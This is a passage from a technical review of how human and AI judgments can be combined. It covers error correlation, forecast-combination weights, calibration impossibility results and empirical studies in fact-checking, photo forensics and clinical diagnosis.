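| 70% | 91.7% | 90.1% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 93.7% | 91.2% | 0.66 |
| 85% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 0.81 |

With a graded score instead of a bare yes or no, a doctor who is right 80% of the time can therefore improve the combined answer if the latent correlation is low enough. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the doctor's whole score is available, while in practice the doctor gives only an answer and a rough rating. Real pairs may also fail the correlation requirement. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives its own conditions on error correlation and reports that current models don't meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks.

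*Complementarity* usually means that a combination is more accurate than both the human alone and the model alone. Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a human and a network together must beat both a pair of humans and a pair of networks. They predicted when this happens using latent correlations of 0.33 between a human and a network, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two different networks, close to the values they had estimated. With two possible answers and networks that are right 90% of the time, adding a second network would raise accuracy to 91.7%. Adding a human instead would do as well if the human were right about 82% of the time, so the doctor with 80% accuracy would be a slightly worse addition than another network. If the human were right more than about 95% of the time, two such humans would do better than the mixed pair. If the human's and network's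 scores were uncorrelated, the minimum accuracy the human needs would fall from 82% to 70%.

In the same experiment, the network's probabilities improved the mixed pairs' accuracy more than the human confidence ratings did. On the least distorted pictures, the pairs were right 93.3% of the time with both, 92.8% without the human ratings, and 91.1% without the network's probabilities. On the most distorted pictures, the figures were 74.8%, 73.8% and 70.1%. The network's probabilities may have helped more because they covered all 16 categories, while people rated only the one they chose.

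The networks, which include AlexNet and VGG-19, date from the 2010s, so the accuracy figures are out of date. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to larger groups. It models the hidden scores of several named experts and one or more classifiers together, allowing any two to be correlated. In its example, a hospital wants the majority opinion of five radiologists on every X-ray but can't afford to ask them all. The method starts with the classifier's probabilities, queries the radiologist whose answer should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, and stops when the majority opinion is predictable enough. On two medical tasks and two sets of everyday images, it predicted the majority without error using fewer questions than the methods it was compared with. However, the paper treats the majority opinion as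 the truth, so the results don't show whether experts and classifiers are more accurate together.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests a simpler method on a task where language models outperformed people. Each of 171 neuroscientists saw three pairs of research abstracts and tried to identify the version in each pair that reported the real results. Three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, did the same task. Each model's answer was the version whose text it predicted better, and its confidence was the size of the difference. The researchers gave each judge's confidence a plus or minus sign according to the answer chosen, multiplied it by a weight fitted to other cases, and added up the results. The sign of the total determined the team's answer.

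Adding a neuroscientist improved all seven possible teams of language models. The fitting took seconds, compared with 12 to 13 days for the model of Steyvers and colleagues. But the researchers deliberately chose test questions on which people and models performed similarly, and avoided the best available models, because a much stronger partner might leave people with nothing to add. The test also had only 100 questions, so this is encouraging evidence for closely matched judges, but we can't conclude much from it about more recent models.

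### Why a fixed rule is not enough

These methods all give the human more influence in some cases than in others. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show why this is necessary. They divide cases into types and give the human and the algorithm an average loss (any measure of error) on each type. They assume that the combination's loss on each type lies between the two. If the human's share of influence is the same on every type, the overall loss is a weighted average of the human's and the algorithm's, so it can't be below the lower of the two. Complementarity is also impossible if the algorithm is at least as good as the human on every type.

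This is consistent with the earlier result that fixed weights can improve numerical forecasts, because the assumption about losses rules out errors that cancel. On the Tuesday when the algorithm was 4 too low and Boris was 6 too high, their squared errors were 16 and 36, but the squared error of their average was 1. Errors in yes-or-no answers can't cancel this way. Giving the doctor a fixed share of influence amounts to following the doctor on a random selection of scans, which makes the results worse whenever the doctor is less accurate overall than the algorithm.

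For complementarity, the human's influence has to be greater where the algorithm does relatively badly. Donahue and colleagues express this as

(H − A) × average weight on the human < Cov(weight on the human, a − h)

H and A are the average losses of the human and the algorithm, h and a are their losses on each type of case, and Cov is the covariance across cases. For the doctor who is sure half the time, the left side is 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the covariance is 0.085. The covariance is larger by 0.035, which is the gain of 3.5 percentage points.

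An example from the same paper shows how much variation between cases matters. Doctors grade the severity of a disease with an average loss of 0.75, and an algorithm with an average loss of 0.50. The doctors have a quarter of the influence on the combined grade for the first type of patient and three-quarters for the second. If the doctors' losses on the two types are 1 and 0.5, and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the combined loss is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. If the doctors' losses are 1.15 and 0.35 and the algorithm's are 0.2 and 0.8, the averages are unchanged but the combined loss falls to 0.45. The combination can still beat the algorithm when both do worse on the same type. For example, the combined loss is also 0.45 when the doctors' losses are 1.48 and 0.02 and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47.

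### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

Varying the human's influence from case to case requires some way of knowing when the human is better. Relying on confidence alone guarantees nothing, even if both sides are calibrated. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this for any fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge, there are situations in which it is less accurate than the least accurate judge.

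Their proof builds such situations from groups of cases that one judge can tell apart and another can't. The table below shows this construction with 240 patients.

| Patients | Model's probability of illness | Doctor's probability of illness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 30% | Ill |
| 30 | 30% | 60% | Ill |
| 20 | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 20 | 0% | 60% | Healthy |
| 70 | 30% | 0% | Healthy |
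| 70 | 0% | 30% | Healthy |

Both judges are calibrated. For example, the model gives 50 patients a 60% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. If each judge answers yes when its probability is above 50%, each is correct for 190 patients, or 79%. The average of the two probabilities is never more than 45%, so the combined answer is always no, which is correct for only 180 patients, or 75%. Following the more confident judge gives the same result.

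Averaging the judges' probabilities does, however, improve the Brier score, from 0.138 for each judge alone to 0.104. Peng and colleagues note that the average's squared error is never worse than the worst judge's. The loss of accuracy comes from turning the average into a yes or no at 50%.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) contains a different impossibility theorem. When outcomes are yes or no, a rule whose result always lies between its inputs can't beat whichever prediction was better on each case. Complementarity is a looser standard because it compares averages over all cases, and the averaged probabilities in the table meet it even though they fail the stricter one.

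The theorem of Peng and colleagues has one exception. Following a calibrated judge who is completely certain is always safe. Using the model's answer except when the doctor gives 0% would be right about 210 of the 240 patients, or 88%. Being 97% sure is not enough, because a doctor's answers at that level can be right 97% of the time overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where the model disagrees.

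Stating confidence therefore removes one assumption behind the negative results, namely that every disagreement looks alike and gets the same treatment. But the judges' confidence levels alone aren't enough to determine how likely each outcome is when particular levels occur together. Peng and colleagues show that this can be worked out if the predictions are independent or if there is a record of both judges' predictions alongside the outcomes. They consider independence impossible to guarantee between a human and an algorithm, so a record is needed. Anyone with past results for the 240 patients could see that one answer of 60% and one of 30% always meant illness, and could classify every similar patient correctly.

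### Finding the cases where the human is better

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used such a record to divide fact-checking between people and an AI system. Both judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The system was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the people's was 71.3%. Using the people's answers for those sentences and the system's for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold from among the best-performing thresholds on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but a range of other thresholds also beat the system alone.

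A broader follow-up found almost no gain. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and groups of people on questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. They set confidence thresholds using some of the questions and tested them on 952 others, where the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9%. Dividing the questions between the model and the people according to confidence gave 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have given about 78%. The model's confidence did little to identify these questions because it was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right.

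Better confidence scores may not solve this when people have information that the system lacks. Nalisnick and colleagues consider systems that pass some cases to a person. The best rule is to pass on a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right, given what the system can observe. If a doctor recognises a problem from a conversation with the patient, the system can't tell that case from others with the same medical record. It can use only the doctor's average accuracy on all of them, so it may keep a case that the doctor would have got right.

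## How should the two forecasts be weighted when accuracy and correlation are uncertain?

The best weight for a human's numerical forecast, w*, depends on the two error SDs and the error correlation. Nobody knows these exactly, and an organisation that has just started using a model may have no record of its errors. The simplest option is to give each forecast a weight of one half, which requires no past data.

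### When a simple average helps

Let m be the stronger forecaster's error SD, and let r be the weaker forecaster's SD divided by m. With equal weights, the variance of the combined error is

(m² + r²m² + 2ρrm²) / 4

The average beats the stronger forecaster alone if this is below m². Multiplying both sides by 4, dividing by m² and subtracting 1 gives

r² + 2ρr < 3

In the running example, the model's SD is 10 and the human's is 15, so r is 1.5 and a simple average beats the model alone only if ρ is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and the break-even correlation of 0.67, including the human's forecast can still reduce the error, but only with a weight below one half. At ρ = 0.5, for example, a simple average raises the RMSE from 10 to 10.9.

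A compromise is to weight each forecast by the inverse of its error variance and ignore the correlation. In the running example, this gives the human a weight of 0.31, whatever ρ is. The table shows the error correlation below which each method improves on the stronger forecaster.

| Weaker SD divided by stronger SD | Simple average | Weights from accuracy only | Best weights, if positive |
|---|---|---|---|
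| 1.1 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 1.73 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The simple average is a good choice when the two forecasters are similarly accurate. If the standard deviation of the weaker forecaster's errors is more than about 1.73 times the stronger one's, the simple average improves on the stronger forecast only when their errors are negatively correlated.

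Hendry and Clements (2002), in *Pooling of Forecasts*, derive an equivalent condition for two models that each leave out a cause the other includes. Their formula has a minus sign before the correlation because it uses the correlation between the two causes, which is the negative of the correlation between the avoidable parts of the errors. Suppose sunshine and school holidays both bring visitors to the museum and tend to coincide. A model that uses only the weather attributes some of the holiday visitors to sunshine, so its forecast is too high on a sunny day in term time. A model that uses only the calendar produces a term-time forecast that reflects the duller weather typical of term time, so its forecast for the same day is too low.

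Averaging two unbiased forecasters protects someone who doesn't know which is weaker, because the average can't have a larger error variance than the weaker one. In the running example at ρ = 0.5, choosing a forecaster by coin toss gives an expected MSE of 162.5, while averaging the two gives 119.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Weights estimated from past errors often produce worse forecasts than a simple average does, even though the average ignores those errors. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, a name that Liu and Vasnev trace to a 2004 paper by Stock and Watson.

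Clemen and Winkler had already documented the problem using forecasts of American gross national product (GNP) from four large economic models. They estimated weights from the previous 20 quarters, taking error correlations into account, and tested them on later quarters for real and nominal growth at four horizons each. The simple average had a lower MSE than the estimated weights in seven of the eight comparisons, and its MSE was 17.6% lower on average across all eight. Weights that treated the models' errors as independent did almost as well, with an average reduction of 17.4%, even though the error correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

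Later evidence is less one-sided. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*, formed 6,648 groups of three participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. On new data, the simple average outperformed the estimated optimal weights in about half of the groups.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights. The usual derivation treats the weights as fixed, but weights estimated from data vary from sample to sample. According to *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), this variation raises the variance of the combined forecast and can make it biased even when the individual forecasts are not.

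Estimated weights are especially unstable when errors are highly correlated. For two equally accurate forecasters and T past cases, the SD of the estimated weight is approximately

½ √((1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)T))

If two forecasts are equally accurate, the correct weight on each is one half. A weight estimated from 20 past cases has a standard deviation of 0.11 if the errors are uncorrelated, 0.19 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.49 if it is 0.9. At 0.9, about 30% of estimates would be below zero or above one. When errors are this highly correlated, the forecasts differ very little, so their record contains little information about which to trust when they do differ.

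Winkler and Clemen (1992) examine this instability in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, using graphs and the sampling distribution of the weights. *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* (Kang, 1986) reports it in both simulations and GNP forecasts, and recommends the simple average in practice. The most extreme cases that Clemen and Winkler report come from weights estimated on five quarters. In one, the four growth forecasts ranged from 3.3% to 8.5%, and the weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4. The combined forecast was −9.0%, while actual growth was 6.8%.

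### How many past cases does a weight need?

When two forecasts are close together, the choice of weight hardly matters, so an unstable weight does little damage. According to Elliott and Liao, estimating the weights of k forecasts from T past cases can be expected, in the best case, to raise the MSE by a fraction (k − 1)/T above the lowest possible value. With four forecasts and 20 quarters, as in Clemen and Winkler's test, that is 15%. The estimated weights in that test had an MSE roughly 21% above the simple average's, so estimation error alone could account for most of the difference.

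For two forecasts the fraction is 1/T, which makes it easy to calculate how long a record has to be. If V* is the error variance with the best weights and V is the error variance of the alternative, estimated weights are better on average when

T > V* / (V − V*)

In the running example at ρ = 0.5, V* is 96.4 and the model alone has a variance of 100, so including the human becomes better than using the model alone after 96.4/3.6, or about 27, cases. The table gives the approximate number of cases for other situations.

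| Error SDs | ρ | Cases needed to beat the simple average | Cases needed to beat the stronger forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.5 | 82 | 4 |
| 10 and 15 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 and 15 | 0.3 | 5 | 7 |
| 10 and 15 | 0.5 | 4 | 27 |
| 10 and 15 | 0.6 | 4 | 144 |

If the errors are normally distributed, the exact numbers of cases are two higher, which matters only when the numbers are small. With this many cases, estimated weights only break even, and getting half of the possible gain takes about twice as many. At ρ = 0.5, that means 54 cases for a reduction in MSE of less than 2%.

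When two forecasters are almost equally accurate, the simple average is so close to the best combination that beating it takes a long record. Elliott and Liao found that participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters had similar error variances. They then simulated many groups of equally accurate forecasters with random positive correlations. In the vast majority of these groups, the best weights would have improved on the simple average by less than 5%.

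The combination puzzle therefore applies mostly to forecasters who are roughly equally accurate. Clemen and Winkler recommend the average for forecasters in the same "league". If a human is clearly less accurate than a model, a few cases are enough to show that equal weights are wrong. Finding weights that beat the model alone is harder, and it takes more cases the closer the error correlation is to the break-even value.

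Ignoring the correlation leaves less to estimate, and Smith and Wallis support doing so. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), a simple average of three forecasting methods reduced the error in most comparisons but increased it by 9.7% in the worst one. Weights inversely proportional to recent error did better on average and limited the worst increase to 2.8%. Such weights still give a much less accurate human too much influence when the human's errors are strongly correlated with the model's. In the running example, they make the combined forecast worse than the model's when the correlation is above 0.48.

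### When conditions change

Even a long record can give the wrong weight if it describes conditions that no longer hold. Suppose the museum opens a new wing and the model's forecasts become 20 visitors too low on average. The attendants see the longer queues, so their forecasts remain unbiased. If ρ is 0.5, giving the attendants' forecast the weight of 0.14 from the old record produces a combined RMSE of 19.8, while a simple average produces 14.8. Before the wing opened, the simple average would have been worse.

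Hendry and Clements argue that shifts like this are common in economics and can make averaging forecasts work better than estimating weights. A forecast that added nothing before a shift may even become the best one afterward, so they see no general case for removing every forecast that looks redundant.

Weights estimated from only recent cases should adapt better, but they are based on less data. Clemen and Winkler tried using 5, 10 or 15 quarters instead of 20 and found only minor improvements and some losses. They also tried giving recent quarters more weight. The average absolute error fell by 2.2% when each quarter counted 1.1 times as much as the one before, but rose by 23.4% when it counted 1.8 times as much.

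Liu and Vasnev proposed a different remedy in January 2026. They noticed that the errors of the averaged airline forecasts from 1953 tended to persist from month to month, with a correlation of 0.54 between consecutive errors. Their correction adds half of the last shortfall to the next forecast, or subtracts half of the last excess. The average was 21 too low in March, so they raised the April forecast by 10.5, which reduced its error from 20 to 9.5. In May the same correction increased the error from 3 to 13. Over the whole year, it reduced the MSE from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had produced.

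Persistent errors also make the standard estimates of the weights less efficient. In forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, combinations with estimated weights had performed poorly, but correcting for this persistence made them competitive. The correction works only if each outcome is known before the next forecast and errors carry over between cases. These conditions may hold for monthly passenger numbers, but there is little reason to expect them to hold for unrelated patients or defendants. The same correction can also improve a single forecast, so its success doesn't show that a second forecaster is useful.

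### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Someone who adopts a new AI model can compare its forecasts with their own straight away, but may not learn which were right for months. Byun and Wilder analyse this situation in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. Their decision-maker knows how accurate the human is and how the human's and the AI's forecasts vary together, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. The decision-maker wants a safe gain, which is a way of using the AI that has no higher expected MSE than the human alone for any AI quality considered possible, and a lower one for at least some.

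In their model, each forecast consists of a part that follows the true value and a part that is noise. The *shared error* is the covariance between the two forecasters' noise. It is positive if the human's forecast tends to be high when the AI's is high, even among days with the same number of visitors. This differs from ρ, which uses the difference between each forecast and the outcome. For example, a person who always gives the long-run average has no noise and so no shared error with anyone, but their ρ with a calibrated model is positive.

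If the shared error is zero or negative, a safe gain is always available, as long as the AI's forecasts are certain to have at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth. If the shared error could be positive, there is a safe gain from giving the AI a positive weight only if

γ < δ × s

Here γ is the largest shared error considered possible, δ is the AI's guaranteed covariance with the truth, and s is the share of the variance in the human's forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and s is 0.4, the shared error has to be below 0.2.

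The guaranteed reduction in MSE is (δs − γ)² divided by the variance of the AI's forecasts. Suppose the outcomes and the AI's forecasts both have a variance of 1, so that the human's MSE in this example is 0.4. With no shared error, the guaranteed reduction is 0.04, or 10% of the human's MSE. It falls to 0.01, or 2.5%, with a shared error of 0.1, and to zero with a shared error of 0.2.

The condition follows from the earlier result about a calibrated model and a human, with the roles exchanged. Byun and Wilder's model scales the human's forecasts so that they are calibrated. The AI's forecasts should therefore get a positive weight exactly when they correlate positively with the human's residual, which is the outcome minus the human's forecast. This means the AI's forecasts must have a higher covariance with the outcome than with the human's forecasts. The decision-maker can calculate the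 covariance with the human's forecasts before any outcomes are known, and so only has to judge whether the covariance with the outcome is certain to be higher.

A decision-maker who knew the AI's quality could benefit from any forecast that wasn't completely redundant, giving it a negative weight if necessary. Without that knowledge, they can't be sure whether the weight should be positive or negative. In one of Byun and Wilder's simulations, with a noise correlation of 0.8, the safe rule beat the human alone only when the human's forecasts were noisier than the AI's. Byun and Wilder interpret this as a move towards automation, since relying on the AI is then justified mainly by the human's weakness.

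If the condition fails, the AI may still improve the forecast, but no gain is guaranteed. A guarantee is a strict standard, and someone willing to accept a small risk of a worse forecast could reasonably use the AI anyway. Byun and Wilder also extend the result to yes-or-no decisions about whether to invest in a project. The safe rule overrides the human's decision only when overriding it would be justified at every possible level of AI quality.

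In their set-up, the AI is added to the human, but the same algebra applies with the roles swapped when a human is added to a calibrated model. The shared error must then be below the human's guaranteed covariance with the truth multiplied by the share of the variance in the model's forecasts that is noise. If that share is 20% and the guaranteed covariance is 0.5, the limit is 0.1. The limit is lower for a better model. This version suits a hospital that has checked thousands of its model's forecasts but has only recently begun to record its doctors' own estimates.

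### Choosing a weight in practice

With a short record, it is safer to move the estimated weights part of the way towards a sensible starting value. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Clemen and Winkler did it by adding imaginary quarters in which the four economic models were equally accurate and all their error correlations were 0.7. The table shows the effect of combining 20 imaginary quarters with 20 real ones when forecasting nominal GNP growth.

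| Horizon | MSE with estimated weights | MSE after shrinkage | MSE of the simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 25.3 | 19.2 | 18.2 |
| Three quarters | 42.2 | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| Four quarters | 76.5 | 53.6 | 47.9 |

Shrinkage recovered most of the lost accuracy where the estimated weights had done badly, and it beat both alternatives at three quarters, where the estimated weights had done well.

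Equal weights were a sensible starting point for these four models, but for a model and a much weaker human, it makes more sense to start from the weight implied by the two error SDs and a cautious guess at the correlation. In the running example, assuming ρ = 0.5 gives the human a starting weight of 0.14. If the human's weight estimated from 20 past cases is 0.40, and the starting weight counts as another 20 cases, the final weight is the average of the two, 0.27.

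The human's weight should usually not go below zero. If the true correlation is 0.5, the human deserves a small positive weight, but about one in five estimates based on 20 cases would be negative. Setting these to zero means using the model alone, which loses little accuracy. It also gives up any benefit from a negative weight, but that benefit is hard to obtain reliably. Clemen and Winkler's similar rule, which kept each combined forecast within the range of the individual ones, reduced the MSE of the estimated weights by 6.9% on average. Simple averaging gave a much larger reduction of 17.6%, so limiting the weights doesn't replace shrinkage.

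With several human forecasters, another option is to average only some of them. Elliott and Liao simulated this by choosing the subset whose average had the lowest MSE over 100 past cases. In one scenario, designed to make the simple average perform poorly, six of the eight forecasters were near-copies of one another. The chosen subset had an MSE of 1.53, against 1.61 for estimated weights and 1.74 for the average of all eight. When seven of the eight made independent errors, the average of all eight did best, with an MSE of 1.16 against 1.21 for the chosen subset.

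Weights also need re-estimating whenever the model changes. Suppose an update reduces the model's error SD from 10 to 7, while the human's stays at 15 and ρ stays at 0.5. The break-even correlation falls from 0.67 to 0.47, which is below ρ, so the human's best weight is now slightly negative. Keeping the old weight of 0.14 would give a combined RMSE of 7.3, which is worse than the new model alone. The weights can often be re-estimated without waiting for new outcomes, by running the updated model on old cases for which the human's judgment and the outcome are on file. This is a fair test only if the developers didn't train the model on those cases and the human hadn't seen the old model's forecasts.

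## Are human and model errors in fact independent?

In the running example, raising the error correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered the human's best weight from almost a third to well below zero. Researchers have measured how closely human and model errors are related in forecasting, in checking photographs and in medical diagnosis. They nearly always find a positive correlation, but the values range from about 0 to above 0.9. Some of this variation reflects real differences between tasks, and some comes from the measures used.

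### Three measures of shared error

For numerical and probability forecasts, researchers can calculate ρ directly. For answers that are simply right or wrong, they can give each judge 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and correlate the two sets of scores. If a and b are the judges' accuracies and c is the share of cases that both get right, this *correlation of correctness* is

(c − ab) / √(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

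If the software is right on 90% of scans and the doctor is right on 80%, both would be right on 72% if their errors were independent. If both are in fact right on 75%, the correlation of correctness is 0.03/0.12, or 0.25. Even at that correlation, the doctor is right on only half of the scans that the software gets wrong, compared with 80% of them if errors were independent.

A related measure is *error consistency*, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare people with image-recognition networks. The software and the doctor are both right or both wrong on 80% of scans, compared with 74% expected for independent judges with the same accuracies. Error consistency is this difference divided by the 26 points between 74% and 100%, which gives 0.23. For two equally accurate judges, it equals the correlation of correctness. When their accuracies differ, neither measure can reach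 1. The software and the doctor could reach at most 0.67 on the correlation and 0.62 on error consistency, because the software must be right on some scans that the doctor gets wrong.

These values aren't comparable with the latent correlations between graded scores. For example, if questions have two possible answers and two judges are each right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.5 gives a correlation of only about 0.29 between whether one judge is right and whether the other is.

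A low correlation of correctness is also easy to achieve. A numerical forecaster who knows nothing has the break-even correlation with a calibrated model, but someone who answers yes or no by tossing a coin has a correlation of 0, because they are right half the time regardless of what the model does. Someone who copies the software on half the scans and tosses a coin for the rest adds nothing to the software's answers, but is right 70% of the time and has a correlation of 0.33 with the software.

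### Errors that come from the outcome

The raw error correlation can mislead in the opposite direction by making independent forecasters look almost identical. Suppose two people forecast events that are as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the best possible forecast is always 50%. Their forecasts deviate from 50% by independent amounts, each with an SD of 10 percentage points. When an event happens, both forecasts are roughly 50 points too low, and when it doesn't, both are roughly 50 points too high.

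Each person's error has two parts:

error = (forecast − best possible forecast) + (best possible forecast − outcome)

The second part is the same for both people and has a variance of 0.25. The first part adds 0.01 to each person's error variance but nothing to the covariance. The error correlation is therefore 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, although the two people share no mistakes.

If the second person's deviations have an SD of 0.2 instead, the error correlation is 0.91. Despite this high correlation, the weaker forecaster still improves the combined forecast, with a best weight of 0.2, because the break-even correlation is √(0.26/0.29), or 0.95. The margin is less than 0.04, and at break-even the weaker forecaster would add nothing.

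The best combination lowers the Brier score from 0.260 to 0.258. This is a reduction of less than 1%, but it removes a fifth of the avoidable error, because nobody could score below 0.250 on these events.

A high error correlation on yes-or-no events is therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes. Researchers have to compare it with the break-even value and report both to more decimal places than usual. Regressing the model residual on the gap between the two forecasts is easier to interpret because it gives the best weight directly. The error correlation is less inflated when events are more predictable. If the best possible forecast is always 10% or 90%, deviations from it with an SD of 0.1 give an error correlation of 0.90.

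Diagnoses and other classifications have the same problem when the recorded answer is sometimes wrong. Suppose two readers are each right about 90% of scans, independently of each other, but the recorded diagnosis is wrong for 5% of the scans. On most of that 5%, both readers are right but are counted as wrong. This raises their measured correlation of correctness from 0 to 0.25.

### Forecasts of events and experiments

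The highest published correlation between human and model errors is 0.963, from *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*. Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5's forecasts with 7,383 forecasts by expert forecasters on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes its questions from prediction markets and statistical series.

Byun and Wilder take this as a sign that a safe gain from using the AI would be hard to achieve. But their theory concerns the noise that the two forecasts share, while 0.963 is a raw error correlation. Randomness in the outcomes alone can make a raw error correlation this high.

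The accuracy figures raise a more basic doubt about the 0.963. The human forecasts had an MSE of 0.514 and GPT-5's had 0.451, while always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The paper's appendix describes the sample but doesn't explain how experts could do so badly. Chance can account for at most 0.25 of either score, so either the experts and GPT-5 were badly wrong in the same direction, or the forecasts don't match the outcomes in the data. The effect of one prompt suggests a mismatch. When the researchers told GPT-5 to give an unreasonable forecast, in the opposite direction from typical forecasters, its MSE fell from 0.451 to 0.216. Asking for an unreasonable forecast should not halve the error, so the 0.963 is best left aside until someone explains these scores.

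The second dataset looks sounder. It covers 43 social science survey experiments, run between 2016 and 2022, for which people and models predicted effect sizes. The human forecasts had an MSE of 0.0104 and GPT-5-mini's had 0.0285, so the model was the weaker forecaster. The error correlation was 0.216. Ignoring bias, the break-even correlation is about 0.60, and the model's best weight is about 0.21. The outcome should inflate this correlation less than a yes-or-no event would, since it is an effect size. Both forecasters still miss the sampling error in each measured effect, which may account for part of the 0.216.

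Byun and Wilder also tried to make the model's errors less like the human ones by changing the prompt. The table shows some of the results.

| Prompt | Error correlation, ForecastBench | Model's MSE, ForecastBench | Error correlation, experiments | Model's MSE, experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.963 | 0.451 | 0.216 | 0.0285 |
| Estimate the human error and correct for it | 0.995 | 0.506 | 0.175 | 0.0230 |
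| Avoid the reasoning in an earlier answer | 0.966 | 0.461 | 0.213 | 0.0185 |
| Forecast in the opposite direction from most people | 0.498 | 0.216 | −0.338 | 0.0351 |

The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset, the contrarian prompt on the experiments. That prompt made the model itself less accurate but produced the best combined forecast. After rescaling, the human forecasts alone had an MSE of 0.00524. Adding the model's ordinary forecasts lowered this to 0.00510, and adding its contrarian forecasts instead lowered it to 0.00490, a reduction of 6.5%. The prompt that most improved the model's own accuracy lowered it only to 0.00519. These differences are small and come from a cautious combination rule, but they fit the theory that making one forecaster less accurate can improve the combined forecast.

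A correlation measured on one topic may not apply to another. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the human and the model on all topics except one and tested them on the remaining topic. For experiments on immigration attitudes and on race and ethnicity, the MSE was in each case about six times as high as with weights fitted on that topic. On ForecastBench's questions about prices, the weights from other topics did better, perhaps because they came from more data.

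### Photographs offered as evidence

People and models can also make different mistakes when they look at the same evidence. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested this with photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 real photographs and used six image generators to make 1,200 synthetic counterparts. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images. Four AI models that can read images (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL) judged all 1,400.

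The correlation in correctness was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and each model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models. The researchers calculated these figures from the 999 images that had at least one definite human answer and a definite answer from every model.

Using several models helped less than one would expect from their number, because their errors overlapped so much. All four missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed only 9.9% of the images.

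Much of this overlap comes from differences between the image generators. People detected 93% of the images made by Qwen-Image-Plus, the easiest generator, and 48.5% of those made by Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest. The four models averaged 97.6% and 5.9% on the same two generators. Even if errors were independent within each generator's images and within the real photographs, pooling all the images would produce correlations of about 0.2 between people and each model, and of 0.56 to 0.75 between models. All four models would miss about 29% of the synthetic images. These figures assume that the synthetic images among the 999 were spread evenly over the generators. Most of the measured correlation may therefore reflect which generators were hard for everyone, and it would change with a different mix of images.

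The human figure also depends on how few people saw each image. Each synthetic image that anyone judged received an average of only about 1.6 definite human answers, so one person's lucky guess or slip often decided whether people counted as right. This noise lowers the correlation with the models. A larger panel judging every image would probably have matched the models' pattern of errors more closely.

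Tan and colleagues recommend combining human review with AI screening, but they report no accuracy for a combined rule. On 18.8% of images, the majority of people were right and the majority of models were wrong. On 10.4%, the models' majority was right and the people's was wrong, and on another 15.2% both were wrong. If all these percentages refer to the same images, the people's majority answer was right on 74.4% and the models' on 66.0%. Always following the people when the two disagreed would still give 74.4%, while always choosing the correct side would give 84.8%.

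No model called a real photograph synthetic, so a better rule would be to accept a model's verdict of "synthetic" and let the person decide all other cases. If a person's errors are independent of Gemini 3 Flash's within each generator's images, this rule catches about 80% of synthetic images, compared with 65% for the person alone and 58% for the model alone.

The drawback is that people wrongly reject 36% of real photographs. When four in five images are synthetic, as in the sample of 999, the combined rule would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 65% for the person and 66% for the model. When half the images are real, the rule would be right 72% of the time and the model alone 79%. The rule beats both the person and the model only if less than about 38% of the images are real. An insurer that receives mostly real photographs would therefore lose accuracy by using the rule, even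 if the errors and their correlation stayed the same within the real and synthetic groups.

### Clinicians' first judgments

In medicine, the best evidence comes from studies in which clinicians record a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, bring together seven such datasets. They list how often each combination of right and wrong answers occurred but don't report correlations, so the correlations in the table are calculated from those counts. The calculations use only the clinicians' first judgments because their final decisions also depend on how they respond to the AI.

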